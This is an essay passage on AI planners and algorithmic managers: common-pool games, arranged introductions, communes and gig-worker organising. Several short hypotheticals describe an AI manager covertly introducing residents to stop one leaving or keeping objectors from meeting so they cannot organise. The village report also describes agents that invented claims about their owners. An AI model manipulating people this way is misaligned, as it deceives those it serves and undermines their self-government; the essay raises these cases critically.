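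### Keeping a common pool going

Three years later, much of the same team gave a planner a harder task. In the game that Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, designed, four players depend on a pool that starts at 200 units, its maximum. In each round, the manager offers every player some of the pool. She returns as much as she likes and keeps the rest as her surplus. Whatever players return grows by 40 percent. If *E* is the total the manager hands out and *C* is the total that players return, then

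new pool = the smaller of 200 and (old pool − *E* + 1.4*C*).

If the manager hands out the whole pool, players must return about 71 percent of it to keep the pool the same size. Any player can earn more by keeping more than 29 percent of their share, but if everyone does so, the pool shrinks.

The simple rules in the experiment mixed equal shares with shares based on the previous round. If the pool holds *R* units and a player returned *c* of the total *C* in the previous round, she receives

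*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*.

The number *w* sets the mixture. When *w* is 1, everyone gets the same, so a free rider loses nothing compared with the others. When *w* is 0, a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, which leaves her with nothing to return and excludes her permanently.

Forty groups played under each rule. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequal players' earnings were by the end of the game. It is 0 when everyone has earned the same amount, and higher when earnings are more unequal.

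| Rule | Games still going after 40 rounds (%) | Players still in those games | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (*w* = 1) | 5 | All four | About 0.1 |
| Half and half (*w* = 0.5) | 30 | All four | About 0.1 |
| Proportional shares (*w* = 0) | 60 | Never all four | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65 | All four in more than half of them | Just over 0.2 |

Inequality was low under the first two rules because most of those groups ran out of units early and nobody earned much. Proportional shares kept more pools from running out, often by leaving a single player in charge of the pool. The trained planner produced about two and a half times the surplus of proportional shares, with less inequality.

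The AI planner shared the pool more equally when the pool was full. When a player returned nothing, it typically withheld offers from her for one to five rounds, then made her a generous offer. The researchers had trained it only to increase total surplus, but sharing equally helped because players without units cannot contribute.

The advantage lasted in a later experiment, where each group played three games in a row, averaging 27.5 rounds per game. Surplus grew from the first game to the third under a retrained planner and fell under proportional shares, even though the researchers had explained the 29 percent limit to the players with proportional shares. In the Colombian villages, by contrast, the imposed limit had lost its effect within a session.

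### A rule that players could read

Koster and colleagues then looked for a short formula that behaved like the planner. They let *w* depend on how full the pool was and used simulated players to find the version with the highest surplus:

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

The high exponent makes *w* tiny until the pool is almost full. Suppose Players A, B, C and D returned 40, 30, 10 and 0 units in the previous round. If the manager had handed out the whole pool, it now holds 1.4 × 80 = 112 units, as in the first row of the table. The other rows show fuller pools but keep the contributions in the same proportions, since the formula doesn't use the amounts each player contributed, only their proportions.

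| Pool (*R*) | *w* | Player A | Player B | Player C | Player D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.000003 | 56 | 42 | 14 | 0 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 86 | 65 | 25 | 4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 80 | 64 | 31 | 15 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Player D gets about 4 units when the pool holds 180, 15 when it holds 190 and a full 50 when it holds 200. Her return to the game therefore depends on how much the other three give back. If they return everything they receive, the pool refills after she has missed two rounds. If they return 80 percent, she misses four rounds before she gets even a small offer. If they return only the 71 percent that keeps the pool level, she stays out for good.

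The formula also treats people who cannot contribute the same as people who refuse to. This caused no injustice in the game, where anyone offered a reasonable amount could return some of it. In a real community, Player D might be unable to contribute because of illness, which a neighbour might know about but the formula would not take into account.

When new groups tried the formula, it produced about as much surplus as the trained planner, with less inequality. The researchers then retrained the planner on data from 990 games and compared the two again, with 80 groups each. The retrained planner produced more surplus, but the formula still left players more equal. Players clearly preferred the formula, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

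The ratings may reflect the way each manager divided the pool, the different explanations players read, or both. Players under the formula read that a full pool meant offers for everyone and a low one meant more for those who had returned the most. Players under the planner read only that it aimed to let all players make as much money as possible, a message Koster and colleagues describe as "intentionally less informative". The ratings therefore do not by themselves show that people will give up some money to live under a rule they understand.

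Telling both groups only the goal would help to separate these causes. If the explanation were the cause, the formula would still have a practical advantage, because it can be explained accurately in three sentences, unlike a neural network.

### Follow-ups with simulated players

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) is a direct successor to the 2025 game, but it uses a simulated population instead of people. Each member belongs to several overlapping pools, and some belong to many more than others. Equal shares reduced cooperation to almost nothing. Proportional shares kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few members have very many links, a trained planner got nearly all members to cooperate, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

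Oin and colleagues then replaced this planner too with a simple rule that performed almost as well. The rule protects the least connected members from running out, pays moderately connected members according to what they contribute, and redistributes from the most connected. Their simulated members change strategy by a formula instead of copying recorded human choices, so the rule still needs to be tested on people.

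McKee's, Koster's and Oin's teams all found that a short rule could do nearly as well as the network it imitated. So an AI system can help discover a rule without running the community afterwards. People could read the rule, try it for a year and vote to change it. Being able to do this may matter more for self-government than the planners' success in the games.

Other researchers have replaced the players with language models and let them govern themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares AI agents that deliberate about their own rules with an outside optimiser that writes rules for them. The optimiser tended to punish free riders, for example with a one-token penalty for anyone who had contributed fewer than 10. The deliberating agents were reluctant to adopt sanctions against one another.

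People may differ from these agents. In Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman's experiment, about half of the students voted to fine defectors. Language models also differ from one another, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length become free riders in a public-goods game. How such agents use the power to make rules is therefore a poor guide to how villagers would use it.

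### The missing comparison

The experiments with people show that a trained planner can beat fixed formulas, random advice and, for one way of dividing money, individual human referees. They do not compare it with a group that can talk and make its own rules. Koster and colleagues said so explicitly in 2025, because they wanted to know what a planner could achieve where people had no such means. Their players could not discuss the pool, vote on the rule or write another one. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiment showed that repeated discussion is a strong alternative.

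The participants were also strangers recruited online for sessions of less than an hour, so they did not have to live alongside one another afterwards. The researchers chose what the planners should maximise, even when that goal was participants' votes. A link in McKee and colleagues' game was a way to make payments, so only field studies of introductions can show whether people linked by a planner become friends. The planners were small neural networks that could not hold a conversation, so the experiments did not test what would happen if a manager could argue with players who refused its advice.

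A fairer experiment could use the 2025 pool game with four kinds of group:

| Group | Who decides how to share the pool |
|---|---|
| Managed | The trained planner |
| Given a rule | The researchers, who impose the readable formula and explain it |
| Self-governing | The players, who can talk, propose rules and vote on them |
| Advised | The players, after an AI system forecasts what each proposal would do |

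Self-governing players could choose the readable formula. A computer could sometimes override the vote and impose the rule that another group had chosen, much as Dal Bó and colleagues did with fines, to separate the effect of choosing a rule from the effect of the rule itself. The explanations would have to be equally informative, and the same people would need to meet for several weeks.

Parts of this design already exist. *Reasoning within and between collective action problems* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which people repeatedly switch rules on and off. The game pauses every fifth turn so that they can decide whether to belong to a club that rates ferries. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) compares governed and ungoverned groups of AI agents across eight language models, and disables different stages of governance to see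 which matter. Researchers could do the same with people, for instance by letting some groups discuss rules but not enforce them.

In the last week, the researchers should switch off the planner and the AI forecasts without warning. The managed groups might earn the most until then but stop cooperating afterwards, because nobody had practised settling disputes or noticed who needed help. Or they might keep sharing, having learned from the planner that forgiving others left them better off. Total surplus in the first few weeks, the kind of score these planners maximise, would not show which outcome to expect.

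## How bonds form when a system arranges who meets

Outside an experimental game, two people whom a manager introduces may ignore each other, become friends, or join the same group and take on duties to it. A manager can therefore affect contact, ties and belonging. Contact means people meet or exchange messages. A tie is a relationship that lasts because both people keep it up. Belonging means membership of a group whose members have obligations to one another, such as taking turns at the washing-up. The manager of the invented settlement can create contact within a minute, but it can only make ties and belonging more or less likely.

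### Nearness, time and obligation

Contact depends heavily on where people live. In the late 1940s, Leon Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back studied married students in a housing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where couples had little choice of flat. On landings with five flats, residents counted 41 percent of their next-door neighbours among the people they saw most socially, but only 10 percent of the neighbours at the far end.

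Bonds form through repeated meetings. In 2019, the communication scholar Jeffrey Hall estimated from people's own reports that new acquaintances needed roughly 50 hours together to become casual friends and more than 200 to become close ones. Some of those hours are probably a result of friendship rather than a cause of it, since people seek out those they like. Helping each other also strengthens bonds. When Ruth's neighbours look after her children and she later nurses one of the neighbours through the flu, they learn that they can rely on each other.

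Members of a community also share costs. Residents who have paid for a shared roof have a reason to care whether it leaks and to notice who didn't pay.

If this is right, the settlement's chore rota and housing list probably affect friendship more than its introductions do. Two residents who share a five-hour shift every week spend 50 hours together in ten weeks, whereas an introduction may lead to one cup of coffee. Moving a family to another house can separate neighbours who were just getting to know each other. Yet residents have less control over these decisions than over introductions. They can refuse every introduction without penalty, but can refuse only one move in three years.

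### Weak ties on LinkedIn

LinkedIn, the professional network, has run very large experiments on arranged contact. They bear on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument in "The Strength of Weak Ties" (1973) that acquaintances are especially useful to people looking for work. He reasoned that close friends tend to know the same things, while acquaintances hear of vacancies elsewhere. Later records from large social networks seemed to contradict him, because people more often followed close contacts into jobs. But ambitious or sociable people may have both more contacts and more job offers, so the records could not show whether the ties themselves led to the jobs.

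Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the algorithm behind "People You May Know", its list of suggested contacts. Some versions led members to form more weak ties, and others fewer. More than 20 million people took part, and they made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. The analysts counted a job as coming through a tie when a member joined a contact's employer at least a year after the contact had started there and at least a year after the two had connected.

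In simple correlations, close contacts again appeared more helpful, but the random variation reversed the result. The chance that a new connection would lead to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. The connections with whom people exchanged the fewest messages helped most.

A system can therefore change people's careers just by suggesting contacts, which LinkedIn's members were free to decline. But these results concern jobs, and the best connection for finding one was often someone the member hardly spoke to. An AI manager that judged its introductions by their usefulness might learn to give residents acquaintances but too few friends.

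### The Air Force Academy squadrons

Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, tried to improve new cadets' grades at the United States Air Force Academy by choosing who was in their squadron. Each squadron has about 30 first-year students, who live in adjacent rooms and eat, play sport and study together. They have little chance to mix with other squadrons in their first year. All of them take the same compulsory courses and exams, so their grades are comparable.

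For years the Academy had filled its squadrons at random, after spreading groups such as women and recruited athletes evenly. Using records from six classes, Carrell and colleagues found that cadets in the lowest third for predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. When the share of these high scorers rose by ten percentage points, a weak student's average rose by about 0.05 grade points. About a fifth of cadets were on academic probation, and the Academy's leaders had the researchers use the finding to design new squadrons that would reduce that number.

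The experiment covered the classes that entered in 2007 and 2008, about 2,700 cadets. Half, chosen at random, went into ordinary squadrons. For the other half, an algorithm looked for the arrangement that gave even the worst-placed weak student as many classmates with high verbal scores as possible. It put many weak and many strong students together and moved most of the middling students into separate squadrons. For the weak students, the average share of classmates with high verbal scores rose from 28 percent in earlier years to 38 percent.

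| Cadets, by predicted grades | Predicted change (grade points) | Actual change (grade points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The weak students did worse in the squadrons designed to help them. The changes are small relative to the average grade of about 2.8, and the drop among weak students narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. But chance does not easily explain the gap between the prediction and the result. When the researchers simulated the experiment 1,000 times, assuming their prediction was right, weak students' grades fell in only 39 runs. The original effect had not disappeared either, since estimates from the ordinary squadrons in the same two years were similar to the original ones, though less precise.

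Carrell and colleagues then asked cadets to name up to five people they had studied with in their first year and up to five friends. Among weak students in the designed squadrons, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17.1 percentage points higher. If everyone had chosen partners at random, the difference would have been 12.5 points, because these squadrons contained more weak students. The other 4.6 points came from the cadets' own choices.

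Friendships showed the same pattern more strongly. With random choices, the share of weak students' friends who had high verbal scores would have risen by 11.2 points, but it rose by 0.4. When cadets could pick their own roommates in the second semester, weak students in the designed squadrons also chose strong students less often than they would have by choosing at random from the people around them.

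Only about a quarter of the cadets gave usable answers to the survey, so the evidence about friendships is weaker than the evidence about grades. Carrell and colleagues are also not certain of the cause. Middling students may have helped a mixed squadron, for example by linking its weak and strong members, and the algorithm had moved most of them elsewhere. On either explanation, the cadets chose whom to spend their evenings with from the people the algorithm had made available.

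### Predicting from past groups

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned that a pattern found under one policy may not hold under another, because people respond to the change. The working-paper version of the Academy study, by Carrell and colleagues, refers to his critique in its subtitle. The researchers had learned how weak students fared in randomly formed squadrons. Their algorithm then created squadrons with a very different mix of cadets, who formed different friendships.

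A closer look at the old records would not have warned Carrell and colleagues. They later checked how weak students had done in the few random squadrons that happened to contain many weak and many strong students. On four of five measures of such a split, these weak students had done slightly better than average.

Any manager that predicts from past groups could forecast accurately for every arrangement it has seen and still be wrong about a new one it creates. Suppose the settlement's manager finds that shy newcomers give higher ratings when they happen to live beside sociable residents, so it moves all the shy newcomers into one row of houses and the most sociable residents into the row opposite. The sociable residents may then spend their evenings with one another, and the newcomers may lose the ordinary neighbours who used to introduce them to others.

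Retraining a planner on people's responses, as in HCMD-zero, is practical when a game takes half an hour. The settlement's housing list changes once a year, so seven rounds of correction would take seven years. A cautious manager would move a few households at a time, leave some comparable ones where they are, and check who eats together as well as how they rate their lives. If it asked residents beforehand, they could also tell it that the plan was bad.

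Marginal Revolution's *The Man of System* (2013) expressed some pleasure at the Academy's failure, because people should not be treated as means. The title comes from Adam Smith, who mocked planners for thinking they can arrange people like chess pieces and forgetting that people move by themselves. The moral complaint would hold even if the plan had worked, since the strong cadets' company would still have been used to raise other people's grades. Random assignment to squadrons also gives cadets companions they did not choose, but nobody selects those companions for their effect on someone else.

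### Introductions in the Agent Village

At Edge Esmeralda, the pop-up village in California, a system proposed introductions that residents were free to ignore, whereas the Academy's cadets could not leave their squadrons. The village ran in Healdsburg from 30 May to 27 June 2026. The organisers expected more than 500 people over the month, with about 150 there at any one time.

Cosmos Institute reports that the experiment ran 239 personal agents. Participants talked to their agents through the messaging app Telegram, and each agent could read the village calendar, book events and remember what its owner had told it. A company called Index Network supplied the system for introductions, which worked in four steps:

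1. A resident told the agent what she was looking for, such as a co-founder, advice about moving or a life partner.
2. Index's system compared these wishes and the residents' profiles to find possible connections.
3. The two residents' agents negotiated. Either could ask a question, demand evidence for a claim, suggest a better reason to meet, or refuse.
4. If both agents found a reason to go on, the system could propose the connection to the two people, who decided for themselves.

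The wishes ranged from selling a spare bottle of milk to finding a new home for a very large dog. About 4 percent touched on sensitive matters such as grief or identity, and Index offered an incognito mode for these.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes that residents gave their agents | 505 | |
| Possible connections found | 9,688 | |
| Connections proposed to people | 572 | 5.9 |
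| Connections that people accepted | 147 | 25.7 |

NS Nodes' newsletter, *Nodes Digest #25*, calculates this as about one accepted match for every 66 possible introductions, but it relies on the organisers' figures and so is not an independent check. The low ratio is not a sign of failure, because the agents were there to discard poor matches. More importantly, "accepted" means only that the two people started chatting. In the terms used above, the village recorded 147 contacts, and nobody has reported how many became ties.

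Some anecdotes are encouraging. One suggestion led two people to discover that they shared a very unusual hobby, and two others who met by chance in a dinner queue found that their agents had already told them about each other. Another resident mentioned to an agent that a trip to the coast would be fun. The agent passed the idea to other people's agents, and someone who heard about it that way invited the whole village. The outing is a better sign than a chat because travelling for an hour in shared cars gives people time together and something to organise.

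About 20 residents also changed how the system worked by writing explicit policies for their agents to follow in negotiations, without any suggestion from the organisers. This gave them more control over introductions than residents of the settlement have, because they could set the terms on which an agent would agree to a meeting as well as refuse one. It also suggests that some people care about how a system represents them to strangers. However, the village attracted an unusual number of people who build software, and residents elsewhere might never think of rewriting an agent's instructions.

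The agents sometimes invented things about their owners. One early tester found that the agent had made up a summary of them, with no source they could identify. When an agent introduces two people, such an error affects both. If it wrongly tells Omar that Nora loves sailing, he may arrive with questions about boats, and she may wonder what else it has told him. Cosmos Institute concludes that people need to see what an agent believes about them, where the belief came from, and how to correct it.

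Some residents also had more promising meetings than they could manage. After one talk, four or five people messaged Ivan Vendrov, an adviser to the experiment, and arranging to see them all became a chore. The agents' introductions cannot account for all of this overload, because 147 connections among the owners of 239 agents come to only about 1.2 each. The village was full of sociable strangers, so residents were already busy. But agents make it easy to propose one more meeting, and no agent has to consider how many evenings the others are trying to fill. If friendship takes dozens of hours, a system that keeps proposing new people could lead residents to have many first conversations but rarely meet the same person again.

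Vendrov wrote the report with Harry Law and Timour Kosters. Kosters is from Edge City, which organises the village, and Cosmos Institute, which published the report on 31 July 2026, was a partner in the experiment. The three are frank about failures, but they were describing their own project. The experiment's plan, Edge Esmeralda (2026), had predicted that people with active agents would make more weak ties than people whose agents were inactive, especially if they did not already belong to a close group. The plan called it a harder question whether those connections would become more than "a polite exchange".

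To answer that question, the organisers promised surveys at the start and end of the month, an anonymised dataset and research report by September 2026, and a paper by October. The July report contains no survey results, and its list of questions for a later experiment includes whether introductions lead to useful relationships. Even with the dataset, a comparison of active and dormant agents would be hard to interpret, because people who use an agent to meet others may already be more sociable. A fairer test would be to give the introduction feature to a random half of residents for the first two weeks, then survey residents some months after everyone had gone home.

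### Whether a bond needs effort

Even an introduction that goes well may cost people something, according to an argument that runs as follows:

1. People learn to trust each other by seeing what the other will risk or give up for them.
2. A manager that finds, checks and schedules their companions removes much of the risk and trouble.
3. Therefore people have less reason to trust the companions it finds.

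The first premise is plausible. A neighbour who crosses the yard to invite Omar to dinner has made an effort for him in particular and risked a refusal. An agent can send a hundred invitations without effort or risk, so receiving one gives Omar little reason to think that anybody wants his company. In the village, the agents' negotiations for accepted connections took a median of 4.9 seconds. The median time between the discovery of a match and both people's agreement was 20 hours, so people may have spent longer considering a connection than their agents spent negotiating it.

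The second premise is only partly true of introductions. The system in the village saved people from having to search for someone to meet and approach a person who might not be interested, but they still had to get through an awkward first conversation and keep their own promises later. The sacrifices that build trust mostly come after people have met, as when a neighbour gives up a Saturday to help Ruth with her children.

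Effort also keeps apart people who would be good friends. Index designed its system for wishes that people never voice because voicing them takes too much effort or feels too exposed. A recently widowed resident might be an excellent friend to another but never mention his grief to a stranger. If approaching people is hard, making friends depends on confidence, which has little to do with how loyal a friend someone would be.

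The argument is stronger against a manager that supplies the help as well as the introductions. Suppose the settlement's manager provides a paid sitter whenever Ruth needs one. Her evenings become easier, and she no longer has to ask favours of people who may resent them. But her neighbours lose an occasion to help her, which would have given her a reason to help them in return. After a few years she may live among pleasant people whom she has never relied on. Average satisfaction ratings might rise throughout, because the loss would not affect them until the sitters stopped coming.

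Cosmos Institute wants future systems to find people for one another, but leave the people to recognise one another and "choose to care". It is reasonable to have systems arrange contact and let people form the ties themselves. Belonging may require more, because members of a lasting group usually have to give something up for it.

### What communes asked of their members

Communes are a useful test of the costly signalling theory of religion because they need their members to share work, and many ask a great deal in return for membership. On this theory, demanding rituals and taboos help a group cooperate because people who do not mean to contribute will not bother to keep them. A commune might forbid alcohol, for example, or require newcomers to hand over their belongings. To test the theory, Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected the rules of 83 nineteenth-century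 American communes.

Sosis and Bressler examined whether communes that demanded more sacrifice from their members lasted longer, and found support for some aspects of the theory. In a 2004 article, Sosis wrote that greater demands were associated with longer survival among religious communes but not among secular ones. This seriously limits a manager hoping to bind people together by requiring sacrifices. People who believe God forbids wine may give it up as an act of devotion, but they may see the same ban as a nuisance if they know it was based on a forecast.

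Another possible explanation is that strict communes attracted people who were already committed and put off everyone else. Their requirements would then have selected devoted members without making anyone more devoted. If requirements only select members, tripling the settlement's $3,000 joining fee would change who came, and exclude people who could not afford it, but would not bring the present residents closer together.

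A 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills suggests that an unpleasant initiation can also create attachment to a group. Women students who were randomly assigned to an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than those who got in easily. Because the assignment was random, the difference cannot be explained by keener students choosing the initiation. But the result does little to recommend difficult initiations, because the discussion was just as dull for everybody. A manager could exploit the same effect to make residents value a group that does little for them.

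One member's sacrifice may also create commitment in the people who see it. Henrich (2009), in *The evolution of costly displays*, discusses the long-suspected connection between deep commitment and acts such as firewalking or animal sacrifice. On his account, people are more inclined to adopt a belief when those who hold it do things that would make little sense if they were insincere. For this to work, the member would have to make the sacrifice willingly. If a manager assigns chores and charges $20 for missing them, the neighbours learn very little about why anyone turned up.

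Modern communes give less support to the idea that faith keeps groups together. Earlier studies had found that religious communes were much more likely to survive. In a sample of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, 63 percent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. After accounting for other differences between the communes, they found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival, but that population, age and land ownership did.

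Bader and colleagues also recorded whether communes charged a joining fee, shared income and ate together. They explain that fees and shared income might help communes survive by deterring people who want to live off others' work, and that common meals might help by giving members a regular chance to look after one another. None of these appears in their summary of what influenced survival. However, the data came from directories that communes chose to join and covered only five years, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

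Ownership matters because a landlord may raise the rent or want the land for something else, and a single member who owns it may lose interest. The settlement's residents depend on the trust in the same way, so giving them the land would probably do more for the community's survival than asking them to give up wine.

A commune's survival is an imperfect sign of its members' attachment to one another. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, quoted by Bader and colleagues, observed that the harder a commune is to enter, the harder it is to leave. People may stay because they love one another or because they have handed over their savings. Zablocki also found that the best single predictor of whether a member would leave was how much love they received from the others. A manager who wants to know whether a community is close-knit would learn more from whom members name as friends than from how few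 have left.

### Whether an arranged friendship is less real

Suppose the AI manager introduces Omar to Nora because it predicts from their records that they will meet again. They do, and a year later they repair bicycles together every Sunday. When Omar's father dies, Nora drives him to the city and stays for the funeral.

Omar and Nora are friends because of what they have done for each other since they met, and the manager did none of it. Aristotle thought that people can quickly wish to be friends, but become friends only after they have spent time together and found each other worthy of trust. Most friendships start with something the friends did not choose, such as a seating plan or the allocation of student flats, so it would be odd to call this one false because of how it began.

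The manager could, however, take over part of what sustains the friendship. It might remind Omar of Nora's birthday, suggest a present and write the message. A diary would also remind him, but he would have written the date in it himself because he wanted to remember it. If the manager handles everything, the message gives Nora no evidence that Omar thought of her. Their friendship might easily survive this, because the Sundays are still theirs. A friendship that consisted mostly of such messages would have little left if the manager stopped sending them.

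The reason for an introduction can matter too. A mutual friend usually hopes that the two people will like each other, but a manager may have other aims. Suppose it noticed that Nora was reading about flats in the city, and introduced her to Omar because residents with a close friend rarely leave. Nora might reasonably feel used when she found out, but she might still want to keep Omar as a friend. Her complaint would be against the manager and the trust, since Omar had no part in the plan.

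A manager can also affect a whole community in ways that don't show up when friendships are judged one at a time. It might introduce only people who get on well, never interfere afterwards, and create hundreds of real friendships. But if it also kept the residents who object to the housing list from meeting each other, they could have nobody to organise with, even if each had plenty of friends.

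## Workers organising under algorithmic management

Drivers and couriers who work through apps have long had trouble finding one another. Since the early 2010s, software has assigned their jobs, set their pay, collected their ratings and closed their accounts, which makes platform work the longest-running real case of people living under automated management. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Unlike the settlement's residents, platform workers can go home after a shift, but they rely on their earnings to pay rent, which players in a half-hour game do not.

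Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines*, a study of how Uber and Lyft drivers responded to it. The term now covers any software that does a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating people. *Algorithmic Management*, a review, uses Wood's three levels to sort such systems by what human managers can still do. At the "conditional" level they step in when the system prompts them, at the "high" level it runs without needing them, and at the "full" level they cannot intervene. Lindsey Cameron, a management scholar at the Wharton School, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that she drove part-time for Uber for three years and never spoke to an employee of the company.

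### A driver's Friday evening

Suppose Dana, an invented driver, works a Friday evening for a ride-hail company. The details differ between cities and companies, but the decisions typically divide like this:

| Moment | What the software decides | What Dana decides |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | Which areas to show as busy | When to log on and where to wait |
| A request | Who receives it, what she sees about the trip and how long she has to answer | Whether to accept |
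| The price | The passenger's fare and Dana's share | Nothing, except by refusing the trip |
| The drive | Which route to suggest | How to drive and whether to follow the route |
| The rating | How the passenger's score affects her standing | How to rate the passenger |
| Going home | Whether to offer a bonus for a few more trips | When to log off |
| Her account | Whether to suspend or close it | Whether to appeal |

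The passenger chooses Dana's score, and in doing so does some of the supervising that a company would otherwise pay for. The company's staff set the software's goals.

Dana makes dozens of choices in an evening, but often with poor information. If she cannot see a passenger's destination before accepting, she may drive across the city for a small fare. The nine-month study *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* concluded that such unequal access to information is fundamental to Uber's control over drivers.

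The worker's last choice, whether to appeal, may matter most. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had lost access to an account. After a later review, the companies themselves cleared nearly half of those 40 of any wrongdoing.

### Confined choice

Many ride-hailing drivers like the work, Cameron (2024) found in a seven-year study. Her explanation builds on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a Chicago machine shop in the 1970s. The machinists there made a game of beating their production quotas. While they played it, they worked hard and rarely asked who had set the quotas. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) places this in a longer history, in which employers first relied on close supervision and the threat of unemployment, and later also on workers' consent.

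Cameron argues that ride-hail software produces consent by dividing the job into many small decisions. Drivers make these choices constantly because another request is always coming, but the choices are confined because the company determines what each one is about. Drivers respond with engagement tactics, in which they generally follow the software's nudges, and deviance tactics, in which they manipulate its inputs, for example by declining several rides in a row in the hope of raising the price. Cameron finds that both tactics, though nearly opposite, make drivers feel skilful and align their efforts with the company's interests. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?* explains that a driver who is trying to outwit the app is still online, as the company wants.

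This sense of control is partly accurate. If Dana learns which streets are busy after a concert and earns more as a result, she has exercised agency by acting on her intentions and changing what happens to her. If she has also thought hard about the job and decided that it suits her, she may count as autonomous by the endorsement tests.

A skilled driver has some control over how the company's rules affect her, but she cannot set them. She has no say in the company's share of the fare or the rating at which she would lose her account, and the company can change the pricing rule she has spent a year learning.

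Confined choice alone does not make platform work worse than ordinary employment. A supermarket cashier doesn't write her own contract either, and has less choice of hours than Dana. The comparison depends on whether workers can bargain and how easily they can leave. Taxi drivers in Oslo find the platforms' software opaque and impossible to negotiate with, yet they don't necessarily experience it as control. They can switch between several platforms and ordinary taxi work, so they don't depend heavily on any one company.

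### What flexible hours are worth

*The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), by Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier and colleagues, uses Uber's records to estimate what drivers gain from choosing their hours. It estimates the lowest pay that drivers would accept for each hour of the week. This minimum changes with childcare, tiredness and other jobs, and the driver's surplus is the amount by which actual pay exceeds it.

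Suppose Dana can earn $20 in each of four hours, and the least she would accept for them is $8, $12, $18 and $30. If she can choose her hours, she works the first three and earns $22 more than the least she would accept, which is her surplus. If she must work all four or none, her surplus falls to $12 because the last hour pays $10 less than she would accept. Chen and colleagues estimated that real drivers got more than twice the surplus they would have had under less flexible arrangements, and that they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work fixed shifts at the same pay.

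Chen had been Uber's head of economic research. The estimates also describe people who had already chosen to drive, and who probably care more about flexible hours than most. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais tested a wider group by offering applicants for American call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and schedule. Most would not accept lower pay to choose their own hours, but the average applicant would give up about 20 percent of her wages to avoid an employer who set her schedule at a week's notice. People seem to value choosing their own hours less than being protected from someone else's control over their time, and this protection is close to what republican political theorists mean by freedom.

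A company could let Dana choose her hours and still bargain with drivers over pay, ratings and dismissals. But pay rules can affect when drivers are able to work. New York City set drivers' minimum pay partly by how much of their time they spent with passengers, which gave companies a reason to limit the waiting time they had to pay for. Uber and Lyft then began locking drivers out of the apps when demand was low.

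Without such a guarantee, low pay can leave workers unable to afford to log off, even if they are free to do so at any moment. Workers told Human Rights Watch, whose *EU* (2026) summarises research in more than a dozen countries, that they spent 30 to 50 percent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. *EU* also cites a French survey, published in March 2026, of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses.

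### Logging off together

Drivers have few colleagues in the usual sense, but they share information in messaging groups and on internet forums. Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, used interviews and forum posts to study how Uber drivers regained some autonomy. They describe drivers guessing how the system works, resisting it, switching, and gaming it. Guessing is more useful when drivers do it together, because each driver sees only her own trips, while a few hundred can work out what seems to trigger a bonus or a warning.

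Drivers can also game the software together. Some of the forum posts urged other drivers to stay logged off until the price rose. In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport switched off their apps together for a minute or two just before flights landed, several times a night. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers logged back on to collect it.

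Logging off together is a commons problem like the firewood game in Colombia. Suppose 20 drivers are waiting, and a trip pays $20 normally or $30 if nearly everyone logs off. A driver who stays online can take the first passenger without queueing, and may also get the higher price. If several drivers do this, the shortage disappears and the price returns to $20 for everyone. The airport drivers had an advantage over drivers scattered across a city because they waited in the same place, where they could agree when to log off and see who was likely to do it.

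By logging off together, drivers raised fares, which none of them could have done alone. But they did not control the pricing rule, and passengers paid the higher fares. Uber responded to Mohlmann and Zalmanson's findings by saying that the behaviour was neither widespread nor permitted, and that it had technical safeguards against it. A company can also stop passing the higher fare on to drivers. Log-offs work only while the software has a weakness to exploit, whereas a negotiated rate would still bind the company once it knew what drivers were doing.

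### Couriers on strike

Food couriers have gone further and openly refused work. In August 2016, Deliveroo proposed a trial in part of London that would pay couriers £3.75 per delivery instead of £7 an hour plus £1 per delivery. A courier who made two deliveries an hour would have earned £7.50 instead of £9, and only those who averaged more than about two and a half would have earned more than before. Couriers stopped work for about a week, and Deliveroo dropped its plan to make the trial compulsory, though payment per delivery later became normal.

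That autumn, Foodora's couriers in Turin also protested against being paid per delivery. Their strike was the first in Italy's gig economy, according to Tassinari and Maccarrone's *Le mobilitazioni dei fattorini della gig economy in Italia* (2018). Foodora raised the fee but kept paying per delivery, and several of the organisers stopped getting shifts.

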